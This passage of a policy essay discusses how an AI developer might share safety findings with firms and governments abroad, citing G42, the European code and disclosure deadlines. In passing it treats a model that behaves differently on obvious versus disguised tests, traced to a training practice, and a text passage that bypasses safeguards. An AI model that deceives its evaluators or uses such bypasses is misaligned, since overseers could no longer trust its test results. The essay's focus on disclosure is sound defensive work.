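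The United Arab Emirates has close security ties with the United States and extensive trade with China. In January 2024, members of Congress raised concerns about the Emirati group G42's links with Chinese companies, including Huawei. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 three months later, after the group had agreed to cut such ties. The Emirates had not joined a new alliance, but G42 became more acceptable because it made specific promises that others could check. A company with a safety finding to share could also ask the recipient for promises, and ask who at the firm would see the finding, whether the firm will publish its weights, and which governments could demand the information.

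Law alone cannot answer the last of these questions. Microsoft gives less information to firms that must report software flaws to a government. But signatories of the European code must tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. If an American company excluded every firm with any duty to report to its government, it might exclude Mistral as well as Zhipu. The two duties differ, because the European one applies after a breach and the Chinese one covers flaws that nobody has exploited. The company would also have to judge what each government is likely to do with the information, which makes alliances relevant again.

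Some obstacles to sharing remain even between allies. The American order on Mythos and Fable in June 2026 also applied to foreigners from allied countries. The European code lets signatories remove material from their safety reports when national security laws require it, so an American developer might have to withhold details even from European regulators.

### A minimum duty

A reasonable minimum would be for the company to publish a usable warning for everyone and give sensitive details only to those who need them and can protect them.

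A usable warning should fit on a page or two and be clear to a non-specialist. The deception warning would name the training practice and say which of the company's models it affected. It would explain how to compare a model's behaviour on obvious tests with its behaviour on disguised ones, and what to do if the two differ. The startup could then switch to another version of the model the same day. The unusual laboratory could stop using the reward method, and the national champion could begin its own investigation.

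The European code makes a similar division. Signatories give the AI Office a fuller version of their safety reports. They publish summaries where these help to reduce serious risks, but remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or expose sensitive commercial information.

For the safeguard bypass, the company would tell the public what kind of safeguard fails and send the passage only to affected developers that can receive it securely. The national champion would probably qualify. If the startup did not, the company could send the passage to the startup's cloud host instead. A government testing institute could also try the passage on the startup's model and report only whether it worked. The startup's users would then not go unprotected because it is small or doesn't belong to an industry body.

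The company would also need a deadline, because it could otherwise postpone even the public warning indefinitely. Under the European code, a signatory can usually delay outside evaluators from publishing their findings about its model by at most 30 business days, unless publication would increase the danger. A company could apply the same limit to its own warnings. The deception warning contains nothing that an attacker could use, so it should not need the full 30 days.

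This minimum does not require the company to find every small firm that might be affected, or to send engineers to help each one. Small firms have responsibilities too. Bryson argues that nobody should take on a project without the resources to handle its liabilities. A startup that adapts a model for biology should at least have someone who reads the warnings about it.
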